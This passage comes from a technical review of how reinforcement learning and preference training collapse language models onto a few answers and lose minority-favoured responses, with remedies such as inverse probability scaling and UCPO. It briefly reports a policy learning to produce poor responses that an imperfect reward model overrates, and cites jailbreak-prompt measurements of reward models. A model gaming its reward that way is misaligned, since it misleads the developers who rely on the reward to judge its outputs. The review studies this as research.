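| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The commonest output every time | 32% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | One output three times, the others once each | Not stated, but every run collapsed |

The runs that started from equal shares show that collapse can happen without an initial imbalance, but they do not distinguish amplification from neutral drift, since drift would also produce an arbitrary winner. The runs that started from unequal shares are more informative. Under pure drift, the most common output would win with a probability equal to its initial share of the correct answers, which was 57% in one set of runs and 41% in the other. It would then have about a 0.07% chance of winning all ten runs, as it did, so amplification explains the result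 much better.

Collapse was incomplete after 300 steps. The final entropies correspond to about 1.2 and 1.4 effective modes out of three, so the other correct outputs still had some probability, especially after the more even start.

Lochab and colleagues compare this process to Pólya's urn, in which one repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The comparison captures the role of chance but understates the amplification. In the classical urn, each colour's expected share stays constant, and the contents settle at a random mixture instead of a single colour. The urn therefore resembles neutral change more than a contest that favours the leader.

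### Whether collapse is inevitable

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* makes the stronger claim that collapse is inevitable regardless of exploration strategy, regularization or optimization algorithm. But its abstract and main theorem describe different dynamics. According to the abstract, the log odds between two outcomes change linearly with their difference in reward, as in the replicator equation. Equally rewarded outcomes would then keep their ratio and not collapse. The theorem instead gives the softmax formula, p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j, under which the more common outcome gains.

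The abstract's rule and the theorem can give opposite results for which answer gains on the other. Suppose a common answer has a share of 60% and a reward of 0.9, a rare one has a share of 10% and a reward of 1, and the remaining 30% earns nothing. The average reward is 0.64. Under the abstract's rule, the rare answer gains on the common one because its reward is higher. Under the theorem, the common answer gains because its share times its advantage over the average reward is larger (0.6 × 0.26 against 0.1 × 0.36). This is temporary, because once the answers that earn nothing have nearly disappeared, the average reward rises above 0.9, the common answer's advantage becomes negative, and the rare one catches up. A lead becomes permanent only if the rewards are equal or if sampling loses the better answer before it can recover.

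The theorem also assumes that training maximizes expected reward alone. Under a KL penalty, equally rewarded answers end up at their reference odds, so training with exact gradients eventually reverses an early lead. An entropy bonus pulls such answers toward equal probability. In the equation that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar derive for natural-gradient training, a bonus of strength ε shrinks the log odds between two equally rewarded answers at a rate of ε. Collapse under a penalty therefore requires another cause, such as sampling noise. Noise could explain why some of the random-integer runs by GX-Chen and colleagues settled on the answer the model initially favoured less.

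Right-or-wrong rewards weaken the argument further. Every correct answer has a reward of 1 and the average reward is the accuracy, so every correct answer has an advantage equal to the error rate. This advantage is 0.5 at 50% accuracy and 0.01 at 99%. The next table continues the earlier example with exact gradients and very small steps, where one unit of time is 1/η steps.

| Accuracy | Share of correct answer A | Share of correct answer B | Ratio of A to B | Time |
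|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 62% | 28% | 2.2 | 9 |
| 99% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 | 66 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% | 13 | 560 |

B gains at first, while the wrong answer is losing probability, and then declines. Each tenfold reduction in the error rate takes nearly ten times as long as the one before. The ratio of A to B grows without limit, so collapse is inevitable in this idealized setting if training never ends and the shares start out unequal. But the ratio's growth slows to roughly the square root of time, whereas the paper predicts exponential growth. If training stops at 99% accuracy, the policy still gives answer B about one time in six.

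GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds this process up. With very large groups, the division rescales the advantages of correct and wrong answers by the same factor, so the policy passes through the same shares in less time. *Rate or Fate?*, which analyses this limit, finds that the error rate falls with the square of time and that the correct mode with the highest initial probability eventually dominates. Smaller groups often stop providing updates before that happens. At 99% accuracy, 92% of groups of eight contain only correct responses, so their advantages are all zero.

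*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also reports an experiment in which a policy moves through a grid toward one of two destinations with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus, the policy reached both destinations early on but ended with nearly all its probability on the one with more paths. This supports the claim that equal rewards do not protect diversity, and it shows that an entropy bonus can be too weak to help. Because the experiment tests only one setting, it does not show that collapse is inevitable. The paper summarizes its evidence more modestly, stating that probability-weighted updates "contribute to collapse, including in settings with equal rewards".

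### From simulated modes to language models

These calculations give each mode a single score, but a language model spreads a mode over many wordings. If every wording had its own score, a mode with share P divided evenly among m wordings would gain only 1/m as fast as a mode with the same share and a single wording. A common answer with many wordings could then lose share to a rarer answer that the model always words the same way. But wordings share parameters, so making one more likely usually makes similar ones more likely too. How much an early lead matters therefore depends on how the model generalizes, which the softmax formula does not capture.

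The simulation also trained on one problem for 300 steps, whereas Lochab and colleagues' experiments with language models went through 10,000 mathematics problems only twice, with eight responses per problem each time. A correct approach with a 1% share on one of these problems had only a 15% chance of appearing among the 16 responses. An early lead on a single problem has little opportunity to compound over two visits, so any collapse must come largely from habits that the model learns across problems.

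Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found signs of such an effect in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3.2 models with RLVR and tracked how each update changed the probability of the original model's correct solutions to problems outside the current batch. These solutions became less and less likely during training. Average accuracy rose, but after about 300 steps pass@256 fell below the original model's level. They argue that sampling from the current policy reinforces the most probable correct solution when the model can produce several, and can reinforce a high-probability error when correct solutions are rare.

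The decline in pass@256 is only indirect evidence of competition between correct modes, because training could also have caused it by making the only known solution to some problems rarer. Ahmadi and colleagues describe the same early-lead feedback in diffusion language models, where different sequences of steps that lead to the same text can compete.

### When agreement is the reward

Some training methods reward commonness directly. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards those that match the most frequent one, so it needs no labels, human raters or checking program. This can raise accuracy if the majority is usually right, but the reward remains high when the majority is wrong. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could get a high reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

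Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse a simpler version in which an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, which is its share p_i. The replicator equation then becomes

d ln(p_i/p_j) / dt = p_i − p_j.

An agreement reward favours the more common answer even with natural-gradient steps, and continues to do so when the other answers have almost disappeared. RLVR favours common correct answers only while the model still gives some wrong answers.

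To counter this, Hwang and Hwang add a term of strength c that pulls the policy toward equal shares for all n possible answers. With natural-gradient steps, the term acts like immigration, as the forward KL penalty does. They prove that the outcome falls into one of three regimes:

- If c is below 1/n, the only stable policies are those dominated by one answer. From almost any start, the answer with the highest initial probability wins.
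- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), every policy ends up with equal shares.
- If c lies between these values, both outcomes are stable and the starting shares decide which occurs.

With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. Suppose c = 0.2 and all answers except the leader are equally common. A leader that starts with 30% of the probability grows to 76%, while one that starts with 20% falls to 10%, level with the rest. The threshold between these outcomes is about 24%. Preventing collapse is therefore easiest early in training, before any answer has a large lead.

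The majority vote in TTRL needs a stronger counterweight than the agreement reward does, because even an answer with a narrow plurality receives the whole reward. For ten answers and groups of 16, Hwang and Hwang calculate lower and upper boundaries of 0.36 and 0.77 for the majority reward, compared with 0.09 and 0.24 for the agreement reward. The majority reward figures apply to policies in which one answer leads and the others are equally common. If GRPO's normalization rescales the reward but not the counterweight, it raises the upper boundary by a factor of about 2.1 for the majority reward and 6.6 for the agreement reward.

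One test of the theory used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter out of ten. The test started from a collapsed model trained on the agreement reward and slowly increased c. In all four runs, the model escaped collapse at the predicted boundary of 0.24 or within one evaluation of it. When c was held fixed, however, the model escaped below the boundary, possibly because the questions shared parameters. The theory treats each question separately, but the model settled on the same letter for most questions, so an answer's lead on some questions can spread to others.

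Hwang and Hwang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with TTRL on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's most common initial answer was wrong on half of them. They measured collapse on problems where no answer initially had 90% of the samples and the model still usually gave a final answer. After 200 steps without a counterweight, at least 95% of the answers were the same on 66–79% of these problems, depending on the random seed. Accuracy on a single attempt over all 128 problems rose from 35% to 48%. But when a separate model picked the best of 32 responses, accuracy fell from 60% before training to 53% after. Training made the model give the majority answer more consistently, but it also removed correct alternatives that a good selector could have found.

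A balancing term that treats all answers alike can preserve those alternatives, but it cannot correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that such a term never changes the order of the answers' probabilities when each problem has its own scores. If the correct answer starts in second place, it may stay probable enough to be sampled, but it will not overtake the leader without a signal that distinguishes right from wrong.

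## How behaviours favoured by a minority are lost

Under RLVR, a correct answer can disappear even though it gets the same reward as other correct answers. Training on human preferences adds a more direct cause of loss, because an answer that fewer people favour gets a lower reward. The evidence in this section comes from human judgments and models trained on them, simulations of preference training, and one study of classifiers, not from RLVR.

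### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose that 60% of raters always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer answer B. The reward model does not receive the rater's identity, so it pools their choices into a single reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, as it did for Cairo and Nairobi. If A and B have equal reference shares, their final odds under the KL penalty are

(0.6/0.4)^(1/β).

At β = 0.1 these odds are about 58 to 1, so B gets less than 2% of the probability. A behaviour favoured by a smaller minority gets much less.

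| Raters who favour B | Final share of B at β = 1 | Final share of B at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 12% |
| 40% | 40% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.0001% |

At β = 0.1, B finishes with 40% only if the reference policy gives it 97.5% at the start. This is a case of the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues describe.

The situation resembles two species competing for one resource. If the policy received each user's group along with the prompt, it could mostly produce A for users who prefer A and B for users who prefer B, much as two bird species can coexist by eating different seeds. Without that information, all users get responses from the same distribution, in which A always has the higher reward.

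Concentrating on A even makes sense if the aim is to satisfy as many users as possible. If users are divided in the same way as raters, a policy that always gives A satisfies 60% of them, while one that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. A policy given each user's group as input could satisfy everyone. The two groups' interests conflict because the policy lacks this information, and always giving A leaves the same 40% of users unsatisfied every time.

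*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that losses also accumulate across aspects of an answer, such as formality, detail and style. If raters split 60 to 40 on each of these three independently, 6.4% favour the minority option on all three. At β = 0.1, the policy would produce that combination about five times in a million.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its mostly high-income customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less often.

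Pairwise choices do not directly record how much the answer matters to each person. Suppose information about the grant leaves 80% of users one unit worse off and the other 20% ten units better off. The average user gains 1.2 units, but the pooled choices are four to one against including it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank answers by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

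If people choose more consistently when they care more, comparisons contain some information about how strongly they feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses this case. It describes standard training as fitting the utility of a "mythical" user who represents everyone. The parameter b measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 2/b of the best possible average utility when b is large. The guarantee for RLHF is at best about half of that, and a limit on KL divergence can make it exponentially worse. These bounds describe worst cases rather than typical data.

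Hidden context can also come from different instructions to raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some labels recorded which response was more helpful and others recorded which was less harmful. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels gave the unsafe response a higher score on 3.7% of these prompts. A model trained on both kinds of label did so on 25.1%.

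One remedy is to estimate a distribution of scores for each response, so that disagreement appears as a wider spread. In a model that did this, ranking responses by the low end of the distribution reduced the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

### Why a compromise can beat both favourites

When there are more than two answers, pooling can also work against the majority's favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative.

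*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the rewards that minimize the loss rank answers by their average win rate. At the minimum, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and the predicted rate increases with the answer's reward. The proof assumes that developers know the true preference rates for every pair and that each answer can have any reward. A real reward model has to generalize from sparse data, so it ranks answers this way only approximately.

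Suppose 60% of raters rank four answers in the order A, C, D, B, and 40% rank them B, C, D, A. The table assumes that the answers have equal reference shares and that all pairs are compared equally often.

| Answer | Average win rate | Fitted reward | Final share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.32 | 10% |
| B | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.02% |
| C | 0.67 | +0.54 | 90% |
| D | 0.33 | −0.54 | 0.002% |

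C takes most of the probability even though it is nobody's first choice and 60% of raters prefer A to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes that Borda count can reject an option that beats every other one head to head. According to Halpern and colleagues, the rule favours widely acceptable answers over those with strong but divided support, and critics argue that this rewards blandness. A compromise may suit a group making one shared decision, but a language model answers its users separately, so there is less reason for it to give them all their second choice.

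The result also depends on which alternatives raters see. Without D, A would win with a score of 0.6, ahead of C at 0.5 and B at 0.4. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the ranking. Halpern and colleagues point out that candidate answers usually come from a model that already concentrates on a few modes, so the number of near-copies may reflect the sampling process more than what people want.

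Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. This replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, A wins three contests, C two, D one and B none. B, the favourite of 40% of raters, now ranks below D, which is nobody's favourite. If A and B are the only answers, the vote turns a 60–40 split into 100–0, and the fitted reward gap has no upper limit.

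### Measurements of whose preferences are lost

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how combining ratings by majority vote affects the models trained on them. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged responses to prompts related to gender. Raters disagreed about the same response in 85% of cases. When they trained models with DPO to be less toxic, keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's rating.

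Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's feedback improved on toxicity by 3.4 percentage points more than models trained on men's. But agreement within each demographic group was low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so demographic groups are a poor stand-in for groups of people with the same preferences.

Forcing a choice between answers can also hide agreement. A question about the year of Malaysia's independence, for instance, can be answered with 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge each response separately as acceptable or unacceptable. For each of 107 prompts, three of the participants judged three responses. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses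 had majority support, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most of the raters accepted.

That figure doesn't show that the participants belonged to groups with different values. They accepted about 65% of all responses. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have met the same condition. Chua and colleagues base their cultural interpretation partly on the participants' written reasons, which are better evidence for it than the count. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, similarly argues that three raters per item are too few to distinguish real differences in standards from noise.

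Some preferences are lost before anyone votes, because the responses on offer don't reflect them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses to everyday chatbot requests. The responses expressed different values, such as religious and secular replies to someone coping with a loss. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same requests. Almost all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' preference scores.

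Raters usually compare no more than four responses. When the researchers sampled four responses from one model, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. Raters cannot vote for an answer they never see, just as a plant species cannot establish itself where its seeds never arrive. Standard training methods failed to learn preferences for these answers from such data.

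Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figure from 15% to 60%. Training on sets generated this way worked much better than training on responses sampled from 21 different models. The models could therefore produce the missing answers, but rarely did so by default.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score the possible answers to opinion survey questions and compared the scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people better overall than others, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

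This differs from earlier findings, cited in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, that language models' opinions are closest to those of liberal, educated and Western groups. A reward model's bias is therefore not a reliable guide to a finished chatbot's bias. Elle also converted rewards into opinion shares with the formula for β = 1 and equal reference shares. Training with a smaller β would exaggerate the differences.

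### When familiarity earns a reward

Raters may also favour an answer because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have met before and to believe text that is easy to process. In their model, the reward is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x),

plus a noise term. Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, and α is the strength of the bias. The probability of the response under a base model, π_ref, serves as a measure of how typical it is.

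To test this, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The response with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α with two base models were 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero.

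These estimates may overstate the bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may be both more probable and more useful. The test also used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response, so the estimates cannot be used in it directly.

Putting the biased reward into the solution of the KL-penalized objective gives

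π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Typicality bias raises the reference odds of equally useful answers to the power γ. Without it, those odds would stay the same at any β. If α and β are both 0.1, for example, γ is 2, and two equally useful answers with reference shares of 80% and 20% end up at 94% and 6%. The bias therefore gives initially common answers a fixed fitness advantage. It does not create positive frequency dependence within a single training run, because the bonus depends on an answer's reference share, not its current share.

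The remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt instead of the model. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The researchers reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, and the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states this way, its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, came close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text.

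In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised diversity, as measured by embeddings, to 1.6 to 2.1 times the level with ordinary prompts. On a poetry task, the base model of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 had a diversity score of 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30%.

Human raters confirmed the gain, but for jokes, most of it came from asking for several jokes at once. The table shows their average ratings of how different two outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

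| Task | One response per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

*Verbalized Sampling* (ICML 2026) shows that many modes that ordinary prompts rarely produce can still be elicited. But the method does not change the policy's answers to ordinary prompts. It is also meant to recover the frequencies in the original training text, where answers favoured by a minority may already be rare.

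### When poorly served users leave

So far, the groups of raters have stayed the same size. In practice, people may stop using a system that serves them badly, which leaves less of their data for the next round of training. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) models this feedback for classifiers, programs that assign labels to inputs such as images. In the model, groups of users take the place of species, and a group's fitness is the accuracy of the predictions it receives. Groups with above-average accuracy grow as a share of all users, and the others shrink.

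If developers train the classifier once and never update it, the group it predicts for most accurately eventually dominates the user base. Average accuracy rises as this happens, but only because the remaining users are easier to predict for.

Saig and Rosenfeld prove that even if a classifier is always retrained to be as accurate as possible on its current users, every stable outcome contains only one group. For any fixed classifier, overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies weighted by their shares, so it changes linearly with those shares. The best achievable accuracy is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex, and its stable peaks are at the corners, where only one group remains. Mixed populations can be in equilibrium, but a small disturbance sends them towards one of those corners. Which group remains can depend on the starting shares (a priority effect).

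Certain imperfections in training make stable coexistence possible. One example is a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example, errors included. Suppose the labels are unreliable for each group's most common type of case, but reliable for the few cases of that type in the other group. Each group then gets better predictions from the other group's data than from its own. A group that becomes rare gets better predictions because more of the data comes from the other group, and so it recovers. Each group therefore limits itself more than it limits the other, which is the ecological condition for stable coexistence.

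The researchers tested both outcomes with neural networks and simulated changes in the user population. In the first experiment, one group of users supplied ordinary photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and the other supplied mirror images. Accuracy was 93.5% with an even mixture and 92.6% with either group alone, so the mixture was better for everyone. But the mixture was unstable because the larger group always received more accurate predictions.

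A correction to the training data in effect added a stabilizing mechanism, which made the even mixture stable in simulation. If one group grows from 50% to 60% of users, developers weight the data as if that group had fallen to 40%.

The second experiment used handwritten digits. One group had mostly even digits and the other mostly odd ones. The researchers mislabelled a fifth of each group's common digits, and the network memorized most of these errors. As the theory predicted, the two groups coexisted stably without any correction.

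No real users joined or left in these experiments, and Saig and Rosenfeld did not study preference optimization, but a similar loop could plausibly affect it. If members of a 40% minority leave because the policy rarely gives the answer they favour, the next set of raters may split 70 to 30 against it. At β = 0.1 and from equal reference shares, this shift would reduce the final share of the minority's answer from 1.7% to 0.02%.

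### Repeated alignment

A loop can also form when the users stay the same. Developers often train a model in several rounds, with raters comparing responses from the latest version, and may also replace the reference policy with a more recent model. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (February 2026), Chen, He and colleagues analyse the long-run effects of these choices.

They focus on identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO in which an answer's reward is its probability of beating a sampled alternative. Let λ be the fraction of the alternatives that come from the current policy, and let m be the weight of the current policy in the reference, with the rest of the weight on a fixed base model. Chen and colleagues identify three kinds of behaviour:

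- The policy settles down from any starting point if m + λs/(2β) is below 1, where s measures how far raters' choices depart from even splits.
- It can oscillate if preferences are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. With three answers, each beating the next with probability ½ + a, this happens when m² + a²λ²/(3β²) exceeds 1.
- It can collapse if raters rank the answers consistently. When m = 1, the top answer eventually takes all the probability. When m is below 1, its share approaches 100% as λ/(β(1 − m)) increases.

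A policy that converges is not necessarily diverse. The next table shows B's share under repeated RLHF or DPO with β = 1, again using the 60-to-40 split. The figures come from reapplying the KL-penalized solution each round, starting from equal shares, and are not results from the paper.

| Weight of the current policy in the reference, m | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
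| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 40% | 1.7% | 0% |

Ten rounds at β = 1, with the reference reset to the current policy after each round, have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1. If the reference moves with the policy, the KL penalty limits only the size of each step, so repeated rounds amount to the unpenalized natural-gradient training that leads to exclusion.

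Chen and colleagues also simulated IPO with preferences derived from HelpSteer. They kept 4,924 sets of four responses with a consistent ranking and 118 with cycles, then ran up to 3,000 rounds on each. Greater reliance on the current policy or a weaker penalty brought entropy close to zero in the consistent sets and increased oscillation in the cyclic ones. A parallel analysis of DPO gave similar results.

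However, the simulations did not use a language model. The researchers created the preferences by picking a quality such as correctness or helpfulness at random for each pair and converting the score difference into a probability. Some of the cycles may therefore come from switching criteria between pairs.

In this analysis, the policy collapses even though the preference data are accurate. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a different failure caused by errors in the reward model. The policy learns to produce poor responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those responses can reinforce the errors. To prevent this, they add a penalty for the policy's influence on the next reward model. Keeping a fixed reference addresses the loss of minority answers, but it does not by itself correct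 errors in the reward model.

### Which minority answers should disappear

Some lost answers don't deserve protection. A few raters may favour a false medical claim or instructions for hurting someone, and developers want training to make such answers rare. Siththaranjan and colleagues use their Pell Grant example to show the harm of ignoring strong minority preferences, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

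Some minority votes may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters sometimes choose without having a preference, or form one only because someone asked. A 60–40 split between behaviours A and B could then mean that everyone slightly favours A and often picks carelessly. In that case, no group of users loses its favourite when B disappears. Asking the same raters again would help distinguish this from a stable division of opinion.

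The case for protecting a minority also depends on why ratings are collected. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. If raters extend the developers' judgment, they have no claim to representation, and a dissenting vote may be a mistake. If they provide evidence, a minority's vote matters when it contains information that others missed. If they have authority to decide how the model behaves, ignoring a minority may be unfair even when its votes add no new information.

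These arguments justify removing harmful or false answers, but not using popularity to identify them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some content unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. Majority voting would discard those judgements. The majority can also favour a falsehood, and some reward models in Elle's study gave higher scores to answers that repeated harmful stereotypes.

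Chua and colleagues acknowledge that some losing answers are invalid. They object that a single score cannot show whether an answer lost because it was unacceptable or because slightly more people preferred another. Any remedy that responds only to rarity has the same problem, because it would help a rare falsehood as much as a rare good answer. Developers therefore need to judge separately which answers are acceptable before they decide which rare ones to protect.

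## Rewards that favour rare responses

Researchers in evolutionary computation, who improve a population of candidate solutions by repeatedly copying and altering the better ones, faced a similar loss of diversity decades ago. Their populations often converged on one good solution even when others were equally good. In 1987 David Goldberg and Jon Richardson proposed a remedy called fitness sharing, which divides each candidate's fitness by a count of the candidates that resemble it:

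shared fitness of i = f_i / Σ_j s(d_ij).

Here d_ij is the distance between candidates i and j, and s falls from 1 for identical candidates to 0 at a distance the designer chooses. Suppose a population of 90 contains two kinds of candidate, with fitnesses of 2 and 1. The numbers settle at 60 and 30, where both kinds have the same shared fitness (2/60 = 1/30). If either kind becomes rarer than that, its shared fitness rises and it recovers. This is negative frequency dependence, and several recent methods for training language models use it.

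The invasion test from ecology shows how well each method protects a rare mode. Let f_i be the score that a method gives mode i. As with the KL penalty, a rare mode i recovers under natural-gradient steps if f_i is above the policy's average score when the other modes are established. The papers that propose these methods do not use this test, so the invasion results are inferences from the methods' formulas.

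### Dividing the reward by the share

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which applies the idea of fitness sharing to a policy:

f_i = r_i / p_i.

If two modes have equal rewards r_i but one appears half as often in the policy's samples, each of its appearances receives twice the adjusted reward, r_i / p_i. The gradient calculation has to treat the p_i in this formula as a constant. Otherwise the shares cancel in the average, Σ p_i (r_i / p_i) = Σ r_i, which doesn't depend on the policy and so leaves nothing to maximize.

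With ordinary gradient steps and one score per mode, the odds between two modes change as follows:

d ln(p_i/p_j) / dt = (r_i − r_j) − (p_i − p_j) · R,

where R is the sum of all the modes' rewards. The first term favours the better mode and the second favours the rarer one. They balance when every mode's share is r_i / R, in proportion to its reward, and the paper proves that training with exact gradients converges to these shares. The method also passes the invasion test. When n other modes have settled, a very rare mode grows at the rate r_i (1 + 1/n), which is positive for any positive reward.

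Three answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 therefore end up with 50%, 45% and 5% of the probability. The second-best answer keeps some probability, which it would lose under ordinary reward maximization, but so does the bad one. Right-or-wrong rewards avoid this problem because a wrong answer gets a reward of zero, so its stable share is also zero.

In practice, the method estimates each share from the group of responses that GRPO samples. Suppose a group of eight contains Cairo six times, Nairobi once and the wrong answer, Lagos, once. The estimated shares of the two correct answers are 6/8 and 1/8, so their rewards become 1.33 and 8. After GRPO's normalization, Nairobi has an advantage of +2.60, each Cairo response has −0.29 and Lagos has −0.87. Ordinary GRPO would give every correct response +0.38. Inverse probability scaling can therefore make a correct answer less likely when it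 is too common.

The main test with a language model used HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems for which a program can list every valid answer. The tasks are to find causal graphs that fit experimental data, block structures that match a view from above, and logical formulas that fit observations. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for each valid answer. The table shows the percentage of all valid answers that appeared in the trained model's samples. FlowRL is an earlier method that trains the policy to match the distribution of rewards.

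| Training method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

The gains are large on average over five random seeds. They come from RLVR on small problems where the program identifies every mode exactly, and each task had at most 50 test problems.

The method also helped a much smaller model design drug molecules. The reward combined predicted binding to a coronavirus protein, general suitability as a drug and ease of synthesis. With the same number of reward evaluations, the method found 7,371 distinct molecules that scored above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for an established method. Above 0.85, the counts were 1,580 and 418.

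### Shifting the update toward rare correct answers

Lochab and colleagues designed uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO) for right-or-wrong rewards. Its objective is

ln P − τ · KL(u ‖ q),

where P is the total probability of correct answers, q is the policy's distribution among them, u is an even distribution over all of them, and τ is the strength of the penalty. Because the divergence averages ln(u/q) over the even distribution, it becomes very large if the policy neglects any correct answer. Only one policy maximizes the objective: it gives no wrong answers and makes all the correct ones equally likely. Lochab and colleagues show that this policy is also the most robust if some unknown set of correct answers later stops working.

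For a correct mode, the score is

f_i = (1 − τ)/P + τ/(m · p_i),

where m is the number of correct modes. The second term grows without limit as the share shrinks, so a rare correct mode can always invade under natural-gradient steps. Ordinary gradient steps add a condition. The rarer of two correct answers gains on the other only when P is above 1 − τ. With τ = 0.2, the value that Lochab and colleagues used, an early lead keeps growing until accuracy reaches 80% and shrinks only after that.

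The practical algorithm is weaker than the objective. It takes the total advantage that GRPO gives to the n correct responses in a group and redistributes it with the weights

w_i = (1 − τ)/n + τ · v_i / Σ_j v_j,

where v_i is inversely proportional to the response's probability. Suppose a group of ten has four copies of answer A, which has a 40% share, one copy of B, which has a 10% share, and five wrong responses. GRPO gives every correct response an advantage of 1. UCPO gives each copy of A 0.925 and the copy of B 1.3. The total is then 3.7 for A and 1.3 for B, compared with 4 and 1 under GRPO. A still receives the larger push, so in a model with one score per answer its lead still grows, only 20% more slowly. If every response in the group is correct, all the advantages are zero and nothing restores the balance.

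Lochab and colleagues report that UCPO kept the three correct outputs in their simulation close to equal, and that larger values of τ preserved more diversity. Slower amplification could explain this if the outputs started nearly equal. Recovery from a very uneven start would need something the calculation above leaves out.

Slower amplification may be enough in a short training run. The next table shows average results on five mathematics benchmarks, as percentages.

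| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
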